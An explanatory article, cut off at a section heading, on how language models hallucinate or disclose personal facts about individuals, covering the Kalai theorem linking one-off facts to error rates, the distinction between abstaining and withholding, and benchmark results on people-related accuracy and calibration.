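# How language models should answer questions about specific facts on individual people

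## What can go wrong when a model is asked about a particular person?

Users ask large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, when someone was born, where they work or live, and whether they have ever been convicted of a crime. These questions ask for personal facts, meaning specific claims about one identifiable person. Models answer them as fluently as questions about chemistry or grammar, but they can hallucinate, which means stating a plausible falsehood as fact. They can also give a true answer that the person had good reason to keep private.

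*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) opens with an example of hallucination about its lead author. The researchers gave DeepSeek-V3, then among the strongest models with downloadable weights, this prompt: "What is Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday? If you know, just respond with DD-MM." Over three attempts the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because Kalai's birthday is in the autumn.

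The model was asked for a date only if it had one, so a reply without a date would have followed the instruction. A model that had picked up a wrong date from some web page would probably have repeated it. Three different dates suggest that the model had no stored date and guessed afresh each time, with roughly a 1-in-365 chance of being right. A user who saw only one reply could not have told from it that the date was a guess. Models have improved since, but Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, still found four leading models of 2025 overconfident on short factual questions. When the instructions set a penalty of three points for a wrong answer and a reward of one point for a right one, all four would have scored higher by declining every question.

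### Knowing and telling

The problem with Kalai's birthday was that the model could not reliably give the right date across different wordings of the question. A stranger's home address poses a different problem, because the model should withhold it even if it can reliably give the right address. Every request for a personal fact therefore raises two separate questions, whether the model can reliably answer correctly and whether it should answer at all.

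Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024) formalize this separation in *Know Your Limits*, a survey of research on when models decline to answer. In their scheme, a system scores each request from 0 to 1 on whether anyone could answer the question as put, how confident the model is in its draft answer, and whether the question and answer respect human values, which they take to include privacy and safety. The system refuses fully if any score is 0, answers fully if all are 1, and otherwise follows a rule its designer chooses for combining the scores. This is useful for personal facts because a high score on one measure cannot offset a zero on another, so a model that is certain of someone's address would still refuse to give it if disclosing it scored 0 on human values.

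Wen and colleagues use "abstention" for every refusal, whatever the reason. Two terms are more useful for questions about people. A model abstains when it declines to answer because it lacks the information, and withholds when it declines because disclosure would wrong or endanger the person, whether or not it has the information.

In an invented example, Orla Venderby sits on the council of a town called Haskmoor. A user asks for the year she joined the council, which is public record, and for her home address, which she has never published.

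| | Proper to disclose (year she joined the council) | Improper to disclose (her home address) |
|---|---|---|
| **The model knows** | Answer: "She joined in 2019." | Withhold: "I can't help with a private home address." |
| **The model does not know** | Abstain: "I don't know when she joined." Hedge if it has partial knowledge: "Probably between 2018 and 2020." | Withhold, in the same words as above |

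If a model answers "I don't know" when asked for some people's addresses and "I can't share that" for others, the refusal confirms that it has the address. Anyone with a list of names could then find out whose addresses the model has. Giving the same refusal for everyone prevents this, even though "I don't know" would sometimes be true. Guessing would be worse than either reply, because an invented address may well be somebody's house.

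Real requests are less clear-cut than the table. A model's confidence may be fairly high for a year but low for the month, and whether it should disclose a fact can depend on who the person is and why the user wants it.

### What each response costs, and to whom

A request for a personal fact can end in a correct answer, a wrong answer, a hedge, an abstention or a withholding. A hedged answer states uncertainty or is less precise, such as "in the autumn" instead of a date. Many tests of models count only correct answers, so they don't show how often a model answers wrongly instead of abstaining. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the first of the two Kalai papers, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini,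 got 22% right and 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. The older model scored two points higher on correct answers, but when it gave a specific answer, that answer was right only about one time in four (24 out of 99), compared with nearly one time in two (22 out of 48) for the newer model.

For factual questions in general, OpenAI ranks a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. That ranking doesn't always hold for questions about people, because a correct answer is sometimes the worst of the three.

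Errors about a particular person can also harm someone other than the user. When a model invents an acronym's meaning, the user bears the consequences and has some chance of noticing. When it invents a fraud conviction for Orla Venderby, the user may lose little, while Venderby may lose a job or a tenancy without ever learning why. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published account of how its models should behave, lists "inaccurate and potentially damaging information about a person" among its examples of model error, and adds that social media may amplify it. Hedging does not always help. "She may have been convicted of fraud" does most of the damage that "She was convicted of fraud" would do, so a hedge that works well for a birth year can be wrong for a crime.

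When an answer is true but should not be disclosed, almost all the harm falls on the person it describes. Ha, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout* that birthdays and phone numbers help identity thieves and scammers, and that home addresses put people in physical danger. They mention a case in which xAI's chatbot Grok gave out an adult performer's legal name and birthdate, which exposed her to harassment. Because the user in such a case gets what he asked for, a developer who relies on user ratings will miss the harm.

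A model can also err by declining a question it could have answered correctly and appropriately, which is called over-abstention. A user who asks for a councillor's voting record, for example, doesn't get it. Over-abstention occasionally harms the person being asked about too. If a court acquitted Venderby, a model that refuses to discuss the case leaves the rumour uncorrected.

Kalai could see that the three dates were wrong because he was asking about himself. Most people whom a model describes are not in the conversation. They also can't easily look up what it would produce about them, since the memory settings in commercial chatbots cover only what the product has saved from a user's own chats. People seem to want a say over how a model describes them even when they don't feel exposed by the description. In studies with 303 EU residents, Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues showed participants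 what GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, produced about them (*Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits*, 2026). The participants did not regard 87% of the outputs as violations of their privacy, but 72% of them wanted the option to erase or correct what the model generated.

### Where an answer comes from

Developers build a chatbot in two stages. They first train a base model, which learns only to predict text. Given the words "Orla Venderby was born on", a base model continues with a date, because dates follow such words. In the second stage, post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant and can train it to abstain or withhold. Post-training does not reliably stop the model from supplying a date, and it is least reliable for one-off facts, which appear exactly once in the training data and cannot be inferred from the rest of it.

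A model answers closed-book when it uses only the information stored in its weights, the numbers set in training. DeepSeek-V3 answered this way in the birthday test. A model with web search can also look up published facts. But search cannot supply an unlisted birthday, as Kalai and colleagues observe in the 2026 paper, and it may return information about the wrong person or a true fact that the model should withhold.

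Confidence is the probability that a model assigns to its answer being right. Researchers estimate it from the model's outputs, including statements such as "I'm fairly sure", or from its internal state. Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy. If a well-calibrated model answers 200 questions about people's employers, each with 70% confidence, about 140 of the answers will be right. If only 90 are right, the model's accuracy is 45% and it is overconfident by 25 percentage points.

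A model can be calibrated without knowing very much. If it spreads its confidence evenly over all 365 days for an unknown birthday, it is calibrated, but any single date it outputs will almost certainly be wrong. Its low confidence is a usable warning if something in the system acts on it. Post-training can make the warning less reliable. In OpenAI's measurements, reprinted by Kalai and colleagues, GPT-4 (2023) was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions as a base model but less so after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards preferred answers.

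### Whom the question is about

How a model fails depends heavily on how much its training data contained about the person. Staufer and Morehouse (2026), in *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, tested eight models on 50 attributes, from eye colour to net worth, for 100 famous people and 100 invented names. Each prompt was a sentence about the person that ended in a word fragment, and the model had to restore the full word. The fragment was either the first two characters of the true value or a random pair of characters. They define "confidence" as how far a model's answers to differently worded prompts converge on one value.

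**Well-known people.** Models seldom make mistakes about a birthday like Einstein's, which appears many times in their training data. In Staufer and Morehouse's test, the larger models gave the recorded date of birth more than 90% of the time, but their answers for net worth or step-parents often matched the record less than 10% of the time. Even for famous people, models can get facts wrong when those facts change or have several true values. Asked for the film-maker Ida Lupino's employer, Grok-3 answered Paramount, which came from a different stage of her career than the reference answer, Warner Bros. Fame also increases the risk of disclosure. Ha and colleagues asked Llama 3.2, a Meta model, about 28 public figures, including judges, and told it not to search. It gave a precise birthday every time and a consistent home address in 54% of cases. These answers can still be wrong, but a correct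 one could endanger some of these people.

**Models can invent details about people with a small public record.** Kalai, for example, is a researcher whose papers are easy to find but whose birthday is not. When his team asked three chatbots for the title of his dissertation, they got three different titles, dated 2002, 2005 and 2007 and placed at three different universities. None had the right title or year. Such errors are hard to spot because the model knows enough to give a plausible answer, as here, where all three titles suited his field, but not enough to give the right one. More generally, Staufer (2025) writes in *What Should LLMs Forget?* that models tend to lump rarely mentioned people together, which limits how well they can reconstruct details specific to one of them.

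A model may have no record of a private person and still produce an answer from the name. For the 303 ordinary participants, GPT-4o reached at least 60% accuracy on 11 of the 50 attributes, including sex or gender (94.4%), sexual orientation (82.9%) and eye colour (74.3%). But a model that gave the most common orientation for every name might do about as well, and a sentence about someone's eyes that ends in "bl" strongly suggests "blue". Accuracy was also much higher for participants who thought their name gave away their background (50.3% against 28.4%). The model seems to have inferred many of its answers from names and averages, and a user can easily mistake these inferences for information about the individual.

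**Invented people.** Invented names make a clean test because no specific answer about them can be right. Most of the eight models were less confident about these names, but they still gave stock answers, sometimes with high confidence, such as "ambidextrous" for handedness or "+1" for a phone number. Staufer and Morehouse write that "Confidence is not correctness". The exception was Ministral 8B, a small model from the French company Mistral, whose confidence dropped nearly to zero on invented names. It was also the least accurate of the eight on famous people.

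**People who share a name.** Suppose a second Orla Venderby, in another town, really does have a conviction for fraud, and newspapers covered her trial widely. A model asked about "Orla Venderby" may report the conviction with high and well-founded confidence, even if the user means the councillor. Measuring the model's confidence in the fact won't catch this error, because the fact is true of the other Venderby. The question doesn't specify which one it is about, so the model should ask before it says anything about a crime. Staufer and colleagues note that well-known namesakes can pull a model toward "famous-name defaults" in this way. Adding a town or an occupation helps to identify the right person, though they warn that the extra detail can itself steer a model toward stereotypes.

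## Why do models invent birthdates and other one-off facts?

Base models pick up some false personal facts from errors in their training text, but in 2025 Kalai and colleagues proved that a well-trained base model will generate falsehoods even if every sentence in its training text is true. Errors are especially likely for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays.

Developers train a base model to give every possible statement the probability with which it appears in human writing, including statements missing from the training text. The proof links success at this task to a minimum rate of error. A program can avoid false statements by answering "I don't know" to everything, or by only reciting true sentences from its training text, but it then fails at the task.

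### Generating statements and judging them

Kalai and colleagues start with the task of judging whether a given statement is valid, which looks easier than writing one. A base model can be turned into a test for validity by accepting a statement if the model gives it a probability above some threshold. If this test makes many mistakes, the model must also generate many errors.

To make this exact, they take a finite set of plausible statements, for instance "Orla Venderby was born on 9 May" and its counterparts for the other 364 days. The valid statements form a set V and the false ones a set E, and |V| and |E| are the numbers of statements in each. The judge then takes a test. Half of the test statements come from the same source as the training text, so they are valid, and the other half are random picks from E. The judge accepts a statement if the model generates it with a probability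 above 1/|E|. For any base model, the following then holds:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

- The **error rate** is the probability that a statement the model generates is false.
- The **misclassification rate** is the share of test statements that the judge gets wrong, either by accepting an error or by rejecting something valid.
- **|V|/|E|** is the number of valid statements divided by the number of false ones. For a single birthday it is 1/364, or 2/364 if "I don't know" also counts as valid.
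- **δ** measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the share of the model's output that lies above the threshold and the share of the true text that does.

The factor of 2 comes from comparing a mistake's share of the test with its share of the model's output. Errors fill half of the test in equal shares, so each one makes up 1/(2|E|) of it. The judge accepts a statement only if the model generates it more than 1/|E| of the time, so any error it accepts makes up more than twice as large a share of the model's output as of the test.

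Now suppose the judge rejects some valid statements that make up 10% of the true text, and therefore 5% of the test. Statements below the threshold make up the same share of a calibrated model's output as of the true text, so about 10%, which is again twice the 5%. There are few valid statements and each gets at most 1/|E| of the output, so nearly all of that 10% must be false. The two subtracted terms allow for the small valid part and for any miscalibration.

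Venderby's birthday shows that the bound can be very close to the true error rate. If the date was not in the training data, the model may give each of the 365 days a probability of 1/365. That is below the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects every date, including the right one. It therefore gets the valid half of the test wrong, a misclassification rate of 1/2. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The inequality gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.725%, and the actual rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

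Ordinary training keeps δ small, which matters because a large δ would weaken the bound. Base models learn by minimizing cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the model gives a lower probability to the text that actually occurs. If a model put too much or too little of its output above the threshold, scaling all the probabilities above the threshold by a common factor would reduce the penalty. Once training reaches a minimum, no such correction remains to be made.

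### From one-off facts to unseen people

A developer can't list the people whose birthdays are missing from the training text, but can use the Good-Turing estimate to predict how often they will come up. Alan Turing devised the method, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. It estimates the probability that the next item will be new as the share of items so far that have appeared exactly once.

If we shuffle all the birthday statements in a body of text and read them in order, the last one introduces a new person only if no other statement is about that person. The chance of this equals the share of statements that are the only one about a person, which Kalai and colleagues call the singleton rate. The next statement from the same source has almost the same chance of being about someone new.

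Suppose Haskmoor has 1,000 residents and the training text mentions their birthdays 1,600 times, with each mention equally likely to be about any resident. A base model that has memorized every birthday in that text then has to complete "was born on" for each resident. On average, the results would be as follows.

| Mentions of the birthday in training | Residents | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 202 | 201 |
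| Exactly one | 323 | 0 |
| Two or more | 475 | 0 |

The singleton rate is 323 out of 1,600, or about 20%, and the model gets about 20% of the birthdays wrong. Kalai and colleagues use the same reasoning in their example, where they expect a base model to err on at least 20% of birthday facts if 20% of those facts appear exactly once.

The 20% in this example is a share of mentions, whereas the share of residents who appear exactly once is 32%. The ideal model gets the birthdays of those 323 residents right and makes errors only about the 202 people it has never read about. The number of one-off birthdays only indicates how many others are missing. A real model often fails to retain a fact after one reading, so it would get many of the 323 wrong as well.

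The formal theorem includes an allowance for chance. For birthdays, with N training statements, it holds with at least 99% probability that

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

For small amounts of text, the allowance outweighs the other terms in the bound. With Haskmoor's 1,600 mentions it is larger than 1, so the theorem guarantees no minimum error rate, and the 20% is only what we should expect on average. With a singleton rate of 20% and perfect calibration, the theorem guarantees an error rate of at least about 8% for a million statements and about 18% for 100 million. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated learner has an error rate no higher than roughly the singleton rate, so nobody can raise the bound much further.

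The link between one-off facts and hallucination goes back to *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023). Its example is a post saying that a certain woman had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. If half of all such posts appear only once in the training text, a calibrated model will make up about half of the ones it generates. The theorem covered models that generate text without a question to answer, and it left out "I don't know" as a possible reply. The later theorem includes both questions and "I don't know" replies. A calibrated base model trained on text full of honest "I don't know" replies learns to abstain about as often as the text does, but it won't necessarily abstain when it lacks the fact.

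### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem applies to calibrated base models, and a model can avoid the errors it predicts by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple system that never hallucinates, made of a fixed database of questions and answers, a calculator, and "I don't know" for everything else. This system isn't calibrated in their sense, because it doesn't reproduce the range of statements that people write. Post-training can also move a chatbot toward abstaining, though common tests discourage this by giving no credit for it. Abstaining reduces coverage, however. A system that abstains on every input also avoids hallucination, as *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) points out, so the useful measure is how many questions a system can answer correctly without making things up.

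The theorem also assumes that each answer is random and independent of the others. Birthdays fit this assumption well, because learning a thousand of them doesn't help a model predict the next one. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) concludes that the training data a model needs for such facts grows in proportion to their number. Employers and home towns fit less well, because they may be partly predictable from a person's profession or family.

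The bound doesn't imply that models must hallucinate facts that appear many times in the training data, since their singleton rate is close to zero. Models rarely get national capitals wrong, for example. But one-off facts are only one cause of hallucination. Titles of books and articles also tend to appear in several places, yet models have been notorious for inventing them. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited capacity may be to blame, since a model must use the same weights to store many other kinds of information.

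Even if calibrated models must hallucinate, making a model less calibrated is not enough to prevent hallucination, as Das and Srivastava (2026) show in *Innovation*. In Kalai and Vempala's setting, a model that gives any probability to statements absent from its training text will almost certainly give some to false ones. If it spreads that probability widely, most goes to false statements, because they vastly outnumber true ones. If it concentrates on a single unseen statement, it has no way to pick a true one. For an unknown birthday, a model that puts all its probability on one date is as likely to be wrong as one that spreads it evenly over all 365.

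This corrects an easy misreading of the theorem, but abstention is still a remedy, because a model that says "I don't know" about unfamiliar people isn't making new claims about them. The argument also depends on all unseen statements being equally likely to be true. Das and Srivastava's conclusion need not hold where a model can infer an unstated fact from others, or where developers can check and correct its output.

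**Limited memory.** A rival explanation is that models invent facts because they have limited memory, not because they haven't seen the true ones. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, consider a memory-limited model that has read every true fact and may reject any other claim. They prove that the memory it needs per fact depends on how much its confidence in true claims must differ from its confidence in false ones. In the simplest case, a model that accepts every true claim and a fraction ε of false ones needs log₂(1/ε) bits per fact.

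The formula can be used to estimate how much memory a birthday takes. Suppose a model should accept a false date for only about 1% of the names it has never seen. Each name has 365 possible dates, so ε must be about 1 in 36,500, and each stored birthday takes about 15 bits. Recording which of the 365 days is right takes 8.5 bits, and the other 6.6 are used to tell familiar names from unfamiliar ones. Guo and Li show that when memory is short, the best strategy under the usual training penalty is to keep all the birthdays and accept some false claims as confidently as true ones, rather than forget some of the birthdays. They observed this tendency in small models trained on random strings, and in larger pretrained models trained further on made-up ID numbers and real book numbers.

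Guo and Li note that Kalai's assumption of calibration describes a different situation, so the two results don't conflict. Kalai and colleagues also allow for errors that come from poor models as well as from missing data. But the explanations differ on how much abstention can achieve. If missing facts were the only cause, a model could abstain on everyone it had never read about without losing any correct answers. If memory is also limited, the model can't reliably tell who those people are, and a developer who suppresses false answers will also make it decline more questions it could have answered correctly. Giving the model documents to consult avoids this trade-off, because the facts no longer have to fit in its weights.

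### Training models on invented biographies

Researchers can't easily count how often a real person's birthday appears in a commercial model's training text, but they can if they write the text themselves. In *Physics of Language Models* (2023), Allen-Zhu and Li generated biographies of 100,000 invented people, picking each person's details at random so that knowing one fact about a person would rarely help predict another.

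Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, adapted this method to follow a model as it learns. They trained a small model (44 million parameters) on 64,000 invented people, each with a unique name and a birthdate, birthplace, university, degree subject, employer and current city. They prepared 25 wordings for each type of fact and, for each person, kept five of them out of training to use in the test, so the model could pass only if it had learned the fact. They compared its results with a "no knowledge" baseline, the best score possible for a model that has learned how common each answer is but nothing about any individual.

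The model learned in three phases. It first quickly learned which answers were possible and how common each one was, which brought it to the baseline. It then stopped improving, and the length of this plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people. During the plateau, the model developed the connections that carry information from a name to the place where the answer belongs. When the researchers supplied these connections from an already trained model, the plateau disappeared. The model learned facts about individuals only in the last phase. The same three phases appeared in models of up to 400 million parameters.

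The model retained much more about people who appeared more often in its training data. In one run with 128,000 people, 8,000 "celebrities" appeared eight times as often as everyone else. The length of the run implies about 89 biographies for each celebrity and about 11 for each of the others. The model was confident and correct about the celebrities but got only around half of the facts right for the rest, even after training on about 11 differently worded biographies of each person. Larger models may need fewer repetitions.

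Zucchet and colleagues also tested the model on 16,000 people who were not in its training data. Shortly after the plateau ended, as the model began to learn facts about individuals, it also began to make confident false predictions about these unseen people. Its predictions became worse than the baseline of ignoring the name and relying on how common each answer was. The model was still less confident about unseen people than about people in its training data, so its confidence gave some indication of whether a person was in that data.

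The singleton rate doesn't explain these errors. Each of the 64,000 people appeared about 32 times, so there were practically no one-off facts and the theorem would allow an error rate of zero. But the theorem assumes that questions concern the same population as the training text, and the strangers came from outside that population. Training had never penalized the model for being too sure about them. Much the same may be true when a chatbot user asks about a private person.

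Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the theorem more directly in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. They first trained very simple models, which choose each item from the one before it, on facts about films. As the share of one-off facts rose from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0 to about 50%. This is half of what a one-for-one reading of the theorem would suggest, but it is within the bound because the theorem subtracts miscalibration, which also rose. The rule that 20% one-off facts mean at least 20% errors therefore holds only for models that are close to calibrated.

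Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned four older language models on sets of biographies drawn from 10,000 invented people, varying the one-off rate from 15.5% to 99.8%. The models learned faster and hallucinated less when the rate was lower. Miao and Kearns also reduced hallucination without changing the one-off rate, by repeating 5% of the biographies ten times each near the end of training. This cut the hallucination rate of one model, T5-small, by about 40%. The repetition made the model overconfident about those biographies, so it generated well-learned statements more often and low-confidence ones less often.

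This is of limited use for questions about a named person, because Miao and Kearns measured hallucination in text that the models generated freely, where a model can avoid errors by writing about familiar people. A user who asks for Venderby's birthday has already chosen the person. On such questions, late repetition did no harm, but the model stopped improving, while a model trained without it kept improving slowly. In the two GPT-2 models, which have the same general architecture as most current chatbots, repetition late in training increased hallucination, and only early repetition reduced it, by 8–10%.

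### Why the invented answer sounds right

Zucchet's model learned which answers were common before it learned anything about individuals, and a model that knows nothing else about a person can still guess a common answer. Real names and descriptions also give many clues to the facts, unlike the names in the invented biographies. A surname may suggest ethnicity and so a likely birthplace, a first name may suggest the decade of birth, and a profession makes certain universities and employers more likely. A base model learns these associations because they help it predict text.

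Suppose a model has to complete "Orla Venderby, a councillor in Haskmoor, was born on". A living councillor could have been born in any of about 70 years, or on any of about 25,600 dates. Her first name and the usual age of councillors might narrow this to 25 years, or about 9,100 dates, but nothing in the sentence helps with the day or month. If the model answers "9 May 1968", the date fits everything the user knows about her but has about a 1 in 9,100 chance of being right.

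Clues of this kind help more with some facts than with others. If Venderby is a solicitor and Haskmoor has three law firms, a guess at her employer could be right one time in three. The model would sound equally certain about the firm and the birthdate, so the user could not tell from the wording that the guess about the firm was thousands of times more likely to be right.

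## How accurate are models about individuals, and does their confidence match?

The best-known test of how often models get personal facts wrong is OpenAI's PersonQA, a set of questions about people, with publicly available answers. OpenAI has published results in system cards, the testing reports it releases with new models. The *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) gives each model's accuracy, which is how often it answered correctly, and its hallucination rate.

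| Model | Correct | Hallucinated | Neither | Correct when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 75% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 64% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 43% |

The last two columns follow from the others if both rates are shares of all questions, as they are in OpenAI's SimpleQA results.

OpenAI expected o4-mini to do worst because smaller models know less about the world. But o3 also hallucinated twice as often as o1, an older model that got fewer questions right. OpenAI attributed this to o3 making more claims overall, both correct and false, but said the cause needed more research. The figures fit this explanation. Out of every 100 questions, o3 answered 29 more than o1, with 12 more right and 17 more wrong. Only about 41% of the extra answers were right, compared with 75% of o1's answers.

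o1 seems to have been especially cautious about people. It left 37% of PersonQA questions unanswered but only 9% of those in SimpleQA, which covers facts of all kinds. o3 left 8% and none.

PersonQA provides little evidence about private people, because it uses only publicly available facts. OpenAI didn't break the results down by type of fact or by how well known the person was. The hallucination rate also counts a wrong birthplace the same as an invented conviction.

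### What OpenAI reports instead

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) omits PersonQA from its hallucination results. The closest replacement is FActScore, a public set of prompts that ask for biographies of notable people. OpenAI combined it with LongFact, whose prompts ask for detailed answers about people, places and broader concepts. OpenAI had o3 grade each response by listing its factual claims and then checking them on the web in batches of ten. The larger reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3, both with and without web browsing.

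The improvement on SimpleQA without web access was much smaller. o3 got 54% right and 46% wrong, while gpt-5-thinking got 55% right and 40% wrong. One likely reason is that a model writing a biography can leave out a birthday it isn't sure of. It can't just leave the date out when a user asks when Orla Venderby was born, so the SimpleQA figures are probably the better guide to such questions.

OpenAI changed its tests again in 2026. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, used past ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged factual errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 and repeated the flagged errors significantly less often. *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) added two more sets, one of conversations with many factual claims and one of difficult medical, legal and financial prompts. An updated Sol had error rates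 roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant on all three sets.

OpenAI chose these prompts because they were hard, so the error rates don't apply to ordinary use. It also doesn't report the 2026 results separately for questions about people, or for answers with and without search. The 2025 results for GPT-5 are therefore more useful for judging the effect of search, even though OpenAI has since released several newer models.

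Anthropic's figures show that strong models still answer many hard factual questions wrongly. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a web page that reproduces the figures, reports that Claude Mythos Preview was correct on 60.1% of questions and unsure on 12.9% in a test called 100Q-Hard, which also isn't specific to people. If the remaining 27% were wrong answers, the model was right about 69% of the time when it answered.

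### Asking models about names

Staufer and Morehouse tested more kinds of personal facts and included ordinary people. Their tool, LMP2 (Language Model Privacy Probe), uses the unfinished sentences described earlier. It combines each of up to five wordings with the true two-character fragment and 20 random ones, giving up to 105 prompts for an attribute with one true value. It then processes the model's answers as follows.

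1. It compares them with the answers to the same prompts about "this person", and discounts those that the model would give for anyone.
2. It ranks the remaining answers by how often they recur and by how probable the model found them, if the developer makes those probabilities available.
3. It reports high confidence if one answer dominates the top 20 and low confidence if many answers are about equally strong.

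Each of the eight models received an F1 score from 0 to 1, which combines the share of its chosen answers that were right with the share of the true values it found. For the 100 famous people, Grok-3 scored highest at 0.54, followed by GPT-5 at 0.47. The small models Qwen3 4B and Ministral 8B scored 0.19 and 0.16. Grok-3 was right in 71% of its answers naming famous people's mothers, compared with 2% for Ministral. The larger models were often more than 80% accurate on sensitive facts about public figures, including religion, party membership and sexual orientation.

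Some of the scoring was too strict. GPT-5 gave "Japan" as the residence of the artist Katsushika Hokusai, which counted as wrong because the recorded answer was the town of Uraga. It also lost credit for giving "doctorate" as Susan Rice's degree because the recorded answer was "Doctor of Philosophy".

The scoring may have been too lenient on dates. The researchers accepted an answer if a language model rated it similar enough in meaning to the true value, and a wrong date in the same format as the right one might pass that check. This may partly explain why even Ministral did well on birthdates. The high birthdate scores for famous people are still good evidence that models store many of these dates, but they may overstate how often models gave the exact date.

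The 303 EU residents each tested GPT-4o on three attributes of their choice and judged the answers themselves. They marked 45% of its top answers as correct, but they often chose attributes that are easy to guess, such as gender. If each of the 47 attributes tested had equal weight, the average would be about 30%.

GPT-4o reached 60% accuracy on 11 attributes, but some of those results rest on very few participants. Only three tested awards, and only eight tested the number of people they had killed, for which GPT-4o could score well by answering "0". Seven of the 11 attributes had at least 20 participants each: gender, sexual orientation, native language, eye colour, hair colour, languages spoken and citizenship.

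GPT-4o did much worse on the facts that users are more likely to want. It got about 29% of places of residence right, 7% of occupations and 4% of birthdates. It was right about employers for one of the seven people who tested that fact, convictions for one of three, and phone numbers for none of four.

### Knowledge or a good guess?

Many of the high scores could come from clues in names or from guessing what is common in the population. The table below compares GPT-4o's results with what a simple guesser might achieve. The guessing rates are rough estimates from general population figures, not from the study.

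| Attribute | What a guesser could score | GPT-4o | Participants who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex or gender | 50% at random, over 90% from most first names | 94% | 105 |
| Sexual orientation | About 90% by always answering "heterosexual" | 84% | 61 |
| Eye colour | 25% by picking at random from four colours | 72% | 54 |
| Blood type | 35–40% by always giving the most common | 40% | 15 |
| Handedness | About 90% by always answering "right-handed" | 6% | 17 |
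| Height | About 5% by always giving the average | 0% | 47 |
| Birthdate | 0.3% for day and month (1 in 365), under 0.01% with the year | 4% | 44 |

The results for gender, orientation and blood type are no better than someone could get by guessing. The birthdate result is well above chance, but it is based on only two correct answers. The prompts also contained the first two digits of the true value. If those digits gave the day of the month, GPT-4o had to guess only the month and year.

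Staufer and Morehouse reasoned that a model which always guessed the most common eye colour would do well on brown eyes and badly on blue ones. GPT-4o's accuracy stayed fairly high for rarer traits, which they consider difficult to explain by naive guessing. They call the analysis exploratory because some groups contained only one person, and they don't rule out that the model relied on clues in the names.

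The most obvious alternative explanation is that a model could guess eye colour from names. People from Poland and Portugal were overrepresented among the participants, and blue eyes are much more common in Poland than in Portugal. A model that guessed "blue" for Polish names and "brown" for Portuguese ones would do well on both colours without knowing anything else about the individuals.

The test's design may also have helped with rarer traits. Its random letter pairs always included a vowel, so a prompt could end in "bl" for a blue-eyed participant but not for a brown-eyed one. Discounting answers the model would give for anyone could also lower "brown" relative to "blue". The same correction might explain the very poor result for handedness, because it would lower "right-handed" too.

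Two other findings suggest that GPT-4o was mostly inferring facts from names. First, it got 45.6% right for people who considered their names rare and 50.0% for people who considered theirs common. If it had stored records of these people, we would expect it to do better on rare names, since fewer people share them. Second, its accuracy differed greatly depending on whether participants thought their name revealed their national or cultural background.

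Accuracy was also higher for facts that participants had seen or put online, at about 61%, compared with 32% for other facts. The model may have learned these facts in training, but it may also have guessed some of them, because the attributes that people most often find online include gender and languages, which are easy to infer. Being online isn't enough for a model to learn a fact, since occupations were online in 83% of cases and GPT-4o still got only 7% of them right.

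Staufer and colleagues conclude that a correct answer alone doesn't show how the model got it. The model may have memorized a record, inferred the fact from clues, combined several indirect references to the person, or relied on what is common in the population. A correct answer is better evidence of memorization when the fact is hard to guess. The researchers put the odds of guessing a full birthdate at less than 1 in 35,000, so a model that reliably gives the correct one without hints has almost certainly stored it.

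A test could separate these explanations by removing the two-letter hints and comparing the model with a guesser that sees only the name. Any advantage over that guesser would be evidence of knowledge about the individual. Testing several people with the same name would also help, because a model that relies on the name alone can't tell them apart.

### Three ways to read confidence

An inaccurate model is less dangerous if its confidence shows which answers to doubt. Researchers who can see only a model's outputs have three main ways to measure that confidence, and each can mislead in a different way.

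**Token probabilities.** A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. If a model gives "9" a probability of 5% and then "May" a probability of 20%, its probability for "9 May" is 1%. But "May 9" and "the ninth of May" have separate probabilities, so the figure for one wording can understate the model's confidence in the date. Some developers don't provide these probabilities. Staufer and Morehouse could get them for GPT-4o and Gemini Flash 2.0, but not for GPT-5, Grok-3 or Cohere's Command A.

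Anyone can ask a model the same question several times and see how often it repeats an answer. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday, which was a clear warning that it was guessing. LMP2 uses a similar idea but varies the wording of the prompt. Agreement can still be high for a wrong answer, because a model may repeat a stock reply or confuse the person with a more famous one of the same name. When the researchers asked on which websites famous people had accounts, the models' average confidence was about 0.57, but only about 2% of their answers were right.

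**Stated confidence** is the easiest to obtain, since a user can just ask the model how sure it is. But the number is more generated text, and it may not mean what the user thinks. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (Şenol, Bernard and Liu, 2026) told models to report a confidence of 0 whenever they hadn't given an answer. Depending on the model, they did so in 7% to 80% of abstentions. Two Claude models often reported values such as 95–98% after abstaining, apparently because they were rating their confidence that abstaining was right.

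### How well stated confidence matches accuracy

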